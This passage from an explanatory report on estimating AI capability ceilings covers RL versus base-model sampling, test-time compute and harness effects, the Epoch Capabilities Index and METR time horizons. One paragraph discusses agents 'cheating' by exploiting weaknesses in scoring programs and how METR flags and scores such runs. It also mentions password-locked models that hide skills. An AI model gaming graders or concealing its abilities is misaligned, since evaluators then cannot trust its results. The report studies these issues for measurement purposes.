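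Yue and colleagues then looked at which problems each model solved. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, the counts were 23 and 20, and the trained model solved one that the base model had missed. They also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. It gave them about the same probability as the answers it tended to write itself, but two problems is a very small sample.

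They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably. On this view, it is an inefficient form of elicitation, since the trained model scores 28% with a single attempt, still far below the base model's 69% with 256 attempts.

Even if the researchers are right, sampling a base model many times would not reveal the limit of every model built from it. They also tested distillation, in which a smaller model learns from solutions written by a more capable one. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Training on a better model's solutions can therefore take a model past its base model's apparent ceiling, but it is still unclear whether a model can do so by practising on its own.

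### Longer training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the training may have been too short and too narrow, and that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve. Their method, ProRL, keeps reinforcement learning going much longer. A penalty normally stops the model from drifting far from a reference copy, and ProRL periodically resets that copy so that the model can continue to change.

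Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the ProRL models. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL. The researchers gave the trained model and its starting model the same number of attempts, between 1,024 and 8,192 per question, on 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and general knowledge. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed every attempt at 175 that the starting model had solved. The seven other trained models in the study also lost more questions than they gained, though one lost only 23 and gained 16.

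Only 9 of the 48 gains were in mathematics. The first ProRL model kept its lead on three tasks from the Reasoning Gym puzzle collection up to the largest number of attempts tested. But some apparent gains disappear with more sampling. On a task about dice, the starting model solved none of the problems in four attempts, 36% in 256, and all of them in 8,192. ProRL solved them all in 32. Testers who stopped at 256 attempts would have thought that prolonged training had made almost two thirds of the problems solvable for the first time.

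More sampling cannot fully settle the question, because even 8,192 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of about 1 in 2,700. Wu and colleagues show why that matters with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which makes every correct answer to a question more likely by the same factor. If the base model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering correctly, and training makes correct answers 1,000 times as likely relative to wrong ones, the chance rises to about 9%. The base model could already produce every correct answer, but 97% of the time, 256 attempts would not have produced any of them.

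In this idealised case, training can bring more problems within reach without losing any, so the losses in real training must have another cause. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute these losses to continued practice on problems the model can already solve. In their set-up, a model attempts each problem eight times per round. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, and pass@256 is so close to 100% that more practice cannot improve it. Practice continues anyway, and the model concentrates on the solutions it already favours. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the model's average single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

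A falling total may hide real gains. When Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times, some became solvable during training, but part of that could be luck. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 72% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256 attempts, even with no training in between. Their second experiment avoids this difficulty because its scores cover whole benchmarks. They trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, which can only make those wrong answers less likely, and the score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on both hard benchmarks.

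But the gains were small. A refined version of the method raised the score with 256 attempts (pass@256) on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three other benchmarks the change was 0.4 points or less. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one set of training problems. They weaken the argument that a falling pass@256 proves nothing new was learned, but they don't show that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities far beyond those of its base model.

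### Lucky answers

The base model's lead at large k may also come partly from lucky guesses. Suppose a test has 100 problems with ten possible answers each. One model picks answers at random. Another reasons its way to the right answer on 60 problems and always gives the same wrong answer on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, they score 10% and 60%. With 44 attempts, the guesser gets at least one right answer on 1 − 0.9^44, or about 99%, of the problems. It now outscores the other model, which is still at 60%, even though it cannot solve any of the problems.

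AIME is less exposed to lucky guesses because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but 1,024 random guesses would still include the right answer 64% of the time, and 8,192 almost always would. With 8,192 attempts in the ProRL comparison, the starting model reached 93.3% on AIME 2024 and the first ProRL model reached 83.3%. Models do not guess evenly across that range, but with so many attempts, correct final answers alone are weak evidence of ability.

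In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the model's written working. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had a smaller model check each solution several times. The base model caught up with or overtook the trained one when only final answers counted. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing, because the base model's training ended before those problems came out.

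Wen and colleagues argue that training improves the reasoning, even though the program marks only the answer, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning and so earns more reward on average. Their proof assumes that sound reasoning is more often right, and it applies only to the training problems. On other tests, the two models were close on MATH-500 and on AMC23, another competition, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

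The result also depends on the checker, a model with only 8 billion parameters. Over many attempts, even a checker that rarely accepts bad reasoning would probably let some through, which would favour the base model. A checker that wrongly rejected the base model's untidy but valid working would favour the trained one. The researchers confirmed some of the checker's decisions by hand and reported results under lenient and strict voting rules, which reduces the risk of both errors.

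Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses, and read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and 24 had at least one valid solution. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, five of the six clear cases had at least one valid solution. Lucky guesses are also an unlikely explanation for the crossing in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test. They probably account for much of the base model's lead on AIME at very large k, but not for the whole pattern.

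### Old steps in new combinations

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%, and has a 73% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the problem 17% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that this is a new capability, even though the model could already do every step.

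The researchers tested the idea with four artificial algebra systems, designed so that models could not have seen them in pre-training. They trained models only on single operations, then tested them on unseen problems with two to five operations. Success on these longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. After training, the models could solve some problems they had never solved before, but they became worse at others, including some single operations.

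Estimating a ceiling from the base model gets harder as tasks get longer. With ten steps, the same improvement in each step raises the success rate from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 35. Testers would have to measure the steps separately, and they would still need to know how reliable further training could make each one.

### Teaching or revealing

Suppose testers fine-tune a model on 5,000 worked examples of finding flaws in software, and its score rises from 5% to 60%. The model may have had the skill all along, or the examples may have taught it. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker who can fine-tune the model. It matters a great deal if users can only write prompts, because the right prompt might bring out the skill only if the model already had it.

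Fine-tuning a model on examples can add capability, which makes it an awkward way to measure what the model could already do. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same data in two ways and allowed 256 attempts per problem. The model fine-tuned on examples solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six mathematics benchmarks, whereas the one trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer on four. On Minerva, the base model solved 63% of problems, the fine-tuned model 67% and the reinforcement-learning model 55%.

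Training on very few examples is one way to test whether training adds a skill or brings out an existing one. A single translated sentence can't teach a model French, so if the model's French improves sharply after one, the ability must already have been there. Password-locked models often regained most of a hidden skill after one good demonstration, but they needed a few hundred examples to recover on multiple-choice questions, so slow improvement does not prove that training added the skill.

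Testers can also fine-tune a model on an unrelated task. If a model trained on history essays gets better at chemistry, the essays did not teach it the chemistry. They may have taught it to follow the instructions or write out its working. A lack of improvement is weak evidence either way, since the model might need practice on chemistry tasks to show a skill it already has.

A third design leaves part of the skill out of the training examples. Testers might train a model on the French names of animals and test it on the names of tools. If it improves a lot on tools, the examples could not have taught it those names. This works best for facts, because a model cannot work out one from another. Skills that follow rules are harder to divide, because a model that practises adding three-digit numbers may learn to add four-digit ones. As a test of hidden ability, the algebra experiment has the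 same weakness, since its models could learn the operations in training and then combine them.

The most direct check would be to train a control model on the same 5,000 examples. The control would have the same design and size as the original model but no exposure to the subject in pre-training. If it also reaches 60%, the examples are enough to teach the skill. If it stays at 5%, the original model's pre-training contributed something, though perhaps only background knowledge that helped it learn faster. Pre-training a second model for this purpose would be very expensive at the size of the leading systems.

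### An experiment that could settle it

For reinforcement learning, a decisive experiment would need problems that are newer than the base model's training data and whose solutions are practically impossible to guess, such as proofs that a computer checks. Testers would also need to look for the best prompts for the base model. Yue and colleagues gave their base model no worked examples, to keep the comparison even, so they may have underestimated what it could do.

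The testers would then give the base model two batches of 10,000 attempts at each problem. The number of problems it fails throughout the first batch but solves in the second is the number of "gains" to expect from chance. Next they would train copies of the model on different problems, using several recipes and training for much longer than usual, and give each copy 10,000 attempts at each original problem. They should list the problems lost as well as those gained, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends, because neither can be seen from the final score alone.

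Suppose the base model fails all 20,000 attempts at a problem, which puts its success rate below about 0.015%, and a trained copy succeeds one time in ten. Training has made success more than 600 times as likely. People could still argue over whether the ability is new, but sampling the base model would not have revealed it. If many more problems changed this way than chance would produce, testers could not use the base model to estimate the ceiling of its successors. If hardly any did, even after long training, the base model would give a reasonable estimate for those training recipes.

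The experiment would also have to cover larger models and other kinds of work, because the largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters and most of the problems have short answers that a program can check. Yue and colleagues suggest that a model might learn something new by acting in an environment over many turns and responding to what happens, but their experiments did not include this kind of training.

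## Do scores level off when the model gets more compute and better software at test time?

A model's score can rise without further training if testers let it work for longer, make more attempts or use a better harness. If the score then levels off, that level might be the model's ceiling. In experiments so far, scores on some tasks have levelled off early, while scores on others were still rising at the largest budget anyone tried. At least one apparent plateau disappeared when the testers changed the harness.

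### Three ways to spend more

Testers can let a model reason for longer before it answers. They can also have it attempt a problem many times and then choose one of the answers, or give it a longer run with tools, in which it writes code, reads the error messages and corrects its work. They could use a million tokens for one long run or ten separate attempts of 100,000 tokens each. The long run lets the model build on what it finds out, but with separate attempts an early mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

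Long runs need extra software because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Many harnesses use compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier steps when the text gets too long and carries on from the summary.

More reasoning does not always help. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models how many identical items a sequence contained, and found the length beyond which each model usually got the count wrong. They tested 77 models with reasoning turned on and off. The median change in this limit was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Their explanation is that written working helps only if the model can find its place in the sequence again, so a note that says "40 so far" does not help if nothing marks the fortieth item.

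The highest limit among the 205 models in the study was 627 items, but this limit depends on the model having to count for itself. If a harness passed the sequence directly to a short program, the program would count correctly at any length. The model could not retype the sequence for the program, because the two models that Dai and Fan tested on copying began to make mistakes after a few hundred items.

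### Coverage and selected accuracy

Repeated attempts raise two scores. Coverage, or pass@k averaged over a test, is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Selected accuracy is the share for which the final chosen answer is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured both with up to 10,000 attempts per problem.

When a program can check the answers, the share of problems a model solves in at least one attempt is the same as the share for which it can submit a correct answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of faults from real software projects, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, using the benchmark's own tests to identify the successful repairs. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

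MATH, a set of mathematics problems, had no such check. Coverage for a small Llama 3 model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers also tried realistic ways of choosing an answer, including a majority vote and a second model that scored the attempts. The most any of these methods improved accuracy over the same increase in attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Voting levels off because, with enough attempts, the model's most common answer almost always wins. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. The right answer will sometimes win a vote over five attempts, but almost never over thousands. Selected accuracy therefore settles at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is right. This maximum is stable, but it depends on the voting rule as well as the model.

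Coverage has no comparable limit. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability, however small, will eventually produce every right answer. They fitted the curve

c ≈ exp(ak^b)

where c is coverage and k is the number of attempts. If coverage rises with k, the fitted numbers a and b are both negative, so ak^b shrinks towards zero and c approaches 100%. The curve assumes perfect coverage in the end and so cannot reveal a lower ceiling. In practice the end may be very far away. The Pythia models, an older open family, solved none of the programming problems in one benchmark in 10,000 attempts each.

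More recent experiments let the model submit an answer, think again and submit another. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed up to 999 submissions per run. In one condition the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer was saved. Repeated submission improved performance on all five benchmarks in the comparison. Feedback mattered most on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam.

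A programmer with a good set of tests can give a model this kind of feedback, but a scientist with an unanswered question can't, so for her the score with feedback is only an upper limit on what the model might do. The best way to divide the budget also varied. Separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests without tools, and least on tasks where the model works in a software environment and each step changes what comes next.

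### An oracle that picks the best model

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of coverage to a group of models. They ran each of 21 models from 2025 or earlier ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, which covered programming, reasoning, medicine and other subjects. They argue that testing one model once understates what existing models can do, because different models get different questions right.

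The first estimate uses an oracle, an imaginary selector that is given each model's true chance of success on each question and sends the question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average, and the oracle averaged 88.8%.

The researchers estimated each model's chance of answering a question correctly from ten runs, and picking the model with the best results overstates its ability. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and testers run each twice. The better of the two observed success rates is 100% with probability 7/16, 50% with probability 8/16 and 0% with probability 1/16. Its average is 11/16, or about 69%, although each model's true chance is only 50%. With 21 such models and ten runs each, the best observed rate averages 79%. With 1,000 runs each, it would still average about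 53%.

Fowler and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. They calculated the inflated score for different numbers of runs, fitted a curve to its decline, and took the level it approached as the true score. They also built a statistical model in which each question has a topic and a difficulty, and each language model has an aptitude for each topic. The correction lowered the average score only slightly, from 89.4% to 88.8%, but it lowered the score on BigCodeBench, a programming test, from 53.6% to 49.1%. The correction is uncertain because the simplest version of the curve needs about 50 runs per question, and they had ten.

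A second kind of oracle chooses after all the answers are available. The average score reached 95.2% with ten runs of every model and a perfect judge that costs nothing.

The paper describes these gains as reductions in error of 54% and 82%. Both figures are averages of the reductions on each benchmark, which gives a lot of weight to tests that were nearly saturated. For example, an increase from 94% to 99% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, counts as an 83% reduction in error, while an increase from 40.8% to 49% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, counts as 14%. The average error rate itself fell by about 36% with the first oracle and 73% with the second.

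The abstract also says the comparison is at matched cost, which cannot be right for the second oracle, because by the paper's figures running every model ten times costs about 55 times as much as running the top model once. Fowler and colleagues expect that a system could get similar gains for much less by stopping as soon as it has a correct answer.

Such a system would still have to identify the correct answer. With 210 answers to choose from, the second oracle scored 100% on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, but it would almost certainly have done so even if all the models had guessed at random. The 95.2% is therefore the most anyone could score by choosing among these answers, and no usable system has reached it. It is also not the ceiling of any one model, since a longer run or better tools could produce correct answers that are not among the 210.

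### Scores against token budget

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models tools and up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Newer models were still gaining at high budgets, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

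Even if each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points, further gains soon require very large budgets. Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks with 2.5 million tokens and gains four points with each doubling. It would solve about 57% with 50 million tokens, but would need a billion to gain another 17 points. The gains must eventually shrink because the score can't exceed 100%, but a steady trend doesn't show when that will happen.

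Later tests covered other subjects. The table combines results from AISI's *More compute, more capability* with the budgets that McFadyen and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Did scores level off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | Yes, for every model, within the usual budget |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | Not until well past the usual budget, if at all |
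| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | Not until well past the usual budget, if at all |
| TerminalBench | Limited by time | 10 million | Still improving beyond ten times the usual budget |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | 2.5 million in AISI's earlier tests | 50 million | Not for the newest models |

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. In a medical conversation, the model can't check its answers that way.

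The length of the tasks also affects the curve. Across software and cybersecurity tasks, the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Each increase in the budget therefore lets the model complete slightly longer tasks. If a test has few tasks of some lengths, the gap can look like a plateau. For example, if a test has many tasks of up to an hour, none between an hour and a week, and a few that take a week, scores will stay flat over a wide range of budgets even if the model can do the longest tasks with enough tokens.

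A fixed token budget also limits the time horizon. AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens, and of about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI still uses the lower limit for its regular comparisons, because without it the models succeed too often for testers to calculate a horizon. The resulting figures are useful for comparing models but are not intended as maximums.

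Some evidence suggests that long runs level off. AISI notes that METR's results may not show the same continued gains on all software tasks. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr writes that a single attempt typically plateaus as it runs longer, but that testers can add more attempts. The harness may also cause the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues warn that limits on time or steps can flatten a curve, and their own harness ended a run if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

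AISI and Irregular, a security company that worked with it, suggest deciding when to stop by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The cost per success usually falls at first, as a larger budget produces the first successes, and then rises as more of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The most economical budget is the one where the cost per success is lowest, but the model may need a much larger budget to reach its maximum performance.

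### More money for the Erdős problems

On FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 open mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two with one attempt and a $300 limit per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom also tried larger budgets, repeated attempts and changes to the harness. Across all these attempts, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
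| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Lean checks every proof, so coverage and selected accuracy are the same here. The whole effort cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the official run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions.

A pricing error in the official run shows how much the spending limit matters. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that stopped when the harness had counted $300 actually cost between $545 and $572. Another attempt solved problem 1 before the harness had counted $300, but it cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. With a limit of $600, Astra would have scored 3 out of 68.

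Astra also failed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems. This is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it sounds, because each problem had only two to five attempts. If Astra could solve a problem 60% of the time, it would still fail three attempts in a row about one time in sixteen. Epoch AI does not treat the five solutions as a benchmark score, because the budgets and the number of attempts varied between problems, but the solutions do show that Astra could solve more than 2 of the 68 problems.

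### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who completed the same levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives results for Astra with two harnesses, published on the same day. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the record when it gets long.

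| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the gains shrink as effort increases: 16 points from medium to high, then between four and five, then between three and four. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes such flattening as typical. An analyst who saw only these scores might have put Astra's ceiling in the sixties. With the other harness, the same model scored over 96% at every setting. Those scores are also flat, but only because they are already close to the test's maximum.

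The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the 62.7% run, which cost about $26,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize later found an even larger gap on games it does not publish.

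Comparisons between models can be misleading for the same reason. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The Standard harness is fairer for ranking models from different companies, but the adapter is better for measuring Astra's maximum.

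### What a score must state

Anyone who reports a score as a maximum should state the budget for each attempt, the harness, the number of attempts and how the final answer was selected. The selection method needs particular care, because "98% on MATH with 10,000 attempts" can make a model seem like a very good mathematician if readers don't know that the answers were chosen using the answer key.

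The report should also show scores at several budgets, because even a complete description of the test conditions does not show whether a larger budget would raise the score. Astra's score of 2 out of 68 is only a lower bound, even though it has a stated budget and harness, one attempt per problem and a reliable check. The HealthBench results come closer to a maximum, since every model's score levelled off early and the testers went on to allow hundreds of times the usual budget, but they apply only to models working without tools in one particular harness. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking when extra compute stops enabling a model to solve harder tasks.

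## Can a common scale measure beyond the hardest tests?

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so to keep comparing the best models, researchers combine results from many tasks into one scale with no fixed top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. METR's time horizon expresses ability as the length of tasks a model can complete. Both can keep rising after individual tests saturate, but neither can measure a model accurately once it does well on the hardest tasks included.

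### How the ECI joins tests together

Epoch AI developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind and called it a Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks. It works much like chess ratings, which can apply to puzzles as well as players. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores climb from low to high:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

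A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. (On multiple-choice tests with four options, the curve has to start at 25% instead of zero, because a model can guess.)

The formula lets researchers compare models that took different tests. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and 4.7% on a hard one, both with a slope of 1. Its capability equals the difficulty of the easy test and is three units below that of the hard test, so the tests are three units apart. If model B took only the hard test and scored 50%, it must be three units above model A and should score about 95% on the easy test. Epoch estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together for around 200 models and 40 benchmarks from existing scores, so the method costs very little.

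With a slope of 1, the expected score depends on the model's lead over the benchmark as follows:

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

The first two units of improvement add 38 points, while going from three units to five adds only four points. Estimating capability from a score therefore becomes very unreliable near a perfect score. On a 400-question test, a rise from 200 correct answers to 202 corresponds to a gain of 0.02 units, but a rise from 397 to 399 corresponds to 1.1 units. Epoch found that the leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year, so the rise from 397 to 399 would look like almost two years of progress. If this were the only test, a perfect score would imply infinite capability.

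Errors in the answer key distort this estimate more than they distort an ordinary score. If 4% of the key is wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores 96%, which the formula converts to a lead of 3.2 units, even if the model's true lead is ten units.

The ECI of the strongest models therefore depends on the few benchmarks where they still make plenty of mistakes. The other benchmarks show only that the models' ability is well above the tests' difficulty. Adding a harder benchmark helps if some models get middling scores on both it and an older one, since those scores show how far apart the two tests are in difficulty. Without such models, the estimated distance can depend heavily on a few problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 and two of the 68 in FrontierMath Erdős. If both tests had a slope of 1, these scores would put the tests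 7.2 units apart. One fewer success on Tier 4 and one more on Erdős would cut the distance to 6.0, a change equivalent to two years' progress.

Epoch also warns that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks, and that estimates vary with how testers run the models. The statistics cannot correct for poor elicitation, so if every published score for a model understates what it can do, its ECI will be too low.

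### Difficulty in hours

A unit of ECI has no meaning outside the index. METR chose a scale that a reader can picture, the time a skilled person needs for a task. It fits a separate curve to each AI agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2^(α/β). If α is 4.8 and β is 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2^8 minutes, a little over four hours. The same agent's 80% horizon is only about 52 minutes, so anyone quoting a horizon has to give the success rate. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

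The hours describe the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the usual number of human attempts at about four per task in their statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate of the time.

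*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less robust. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and allowing for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length, however, would change the doubling time. METR might have introduced such an error by using better people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

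Another source of uncertainty is cheating, where an agent gets credit by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR runs each task six times, uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and has several people review them before it settles the scores. How cheating is scored can matter a great deal on the longest tasks, where there are few results. Suppose that in ten runs on day-long tasks an agent succeeds four times without cheating, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if testers count the cheating as failure, 57% if they leave those runs out, and 70% if they count them as successes. Depending on that choice, the estimated 50% horizon could be below a day or well above it. Counting cheating as failure can also understate peak capability, since an agent that found a shortcut may have been able to do the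 task properly.

### How the suite ran out

In January 2026 METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, so the upper end of the scale relied mostly on estimates.

The new suite changed the results for models that had not changed at all. The table gives some of the 50% horizons, in minutes, with their 95% confidence intervals:

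| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and this GPT-4's fell by 57%, which made progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. (It also corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, so these are not its latest values.)

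The longer tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but within weeks they were too easy to measure a better model precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, yet the interval's lower end was below GPT-5.2's estimate. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the data gave a reasonable lower limit but almost no upper one.

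When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The Faster, Please! newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described the model as reaching the upper edge of METR's range, roughly 16 hours. A figure at the edge of the range is best read as a minimum.

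### Longer tasks and tests of judgment

METR's next attempt came on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. In the rest of the title, they described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article.

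*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the technology news site The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. These figures are second-hand and lack confidence intervals, and the human times for such long tasks are estimates. If those estimates were off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, a horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

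The models did much worse when the work called for judgment. In one exercise they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks matter for automating research, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative evaluations and found the weak results unsurprising.

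But a complete failure has the same drawback as a perfect score. If none of the designs is useful, the exercise cannot distinguish a model that almost produced a useful design from a model that did not come close. It also doesn't help staff predict when the first success will come. Staff could learn more by ranking the designs, or by mixing them with designs from junior researchers and scoring them all without knowing who wrote them.

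### Is every tenfold increase the same size?

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In its formula, METR also assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

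They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. They used the same curve for all the systems. In their fuller version, a task can also be harder or easier than its length would suggest, and tasks from the same family tend to differ in the same direction.

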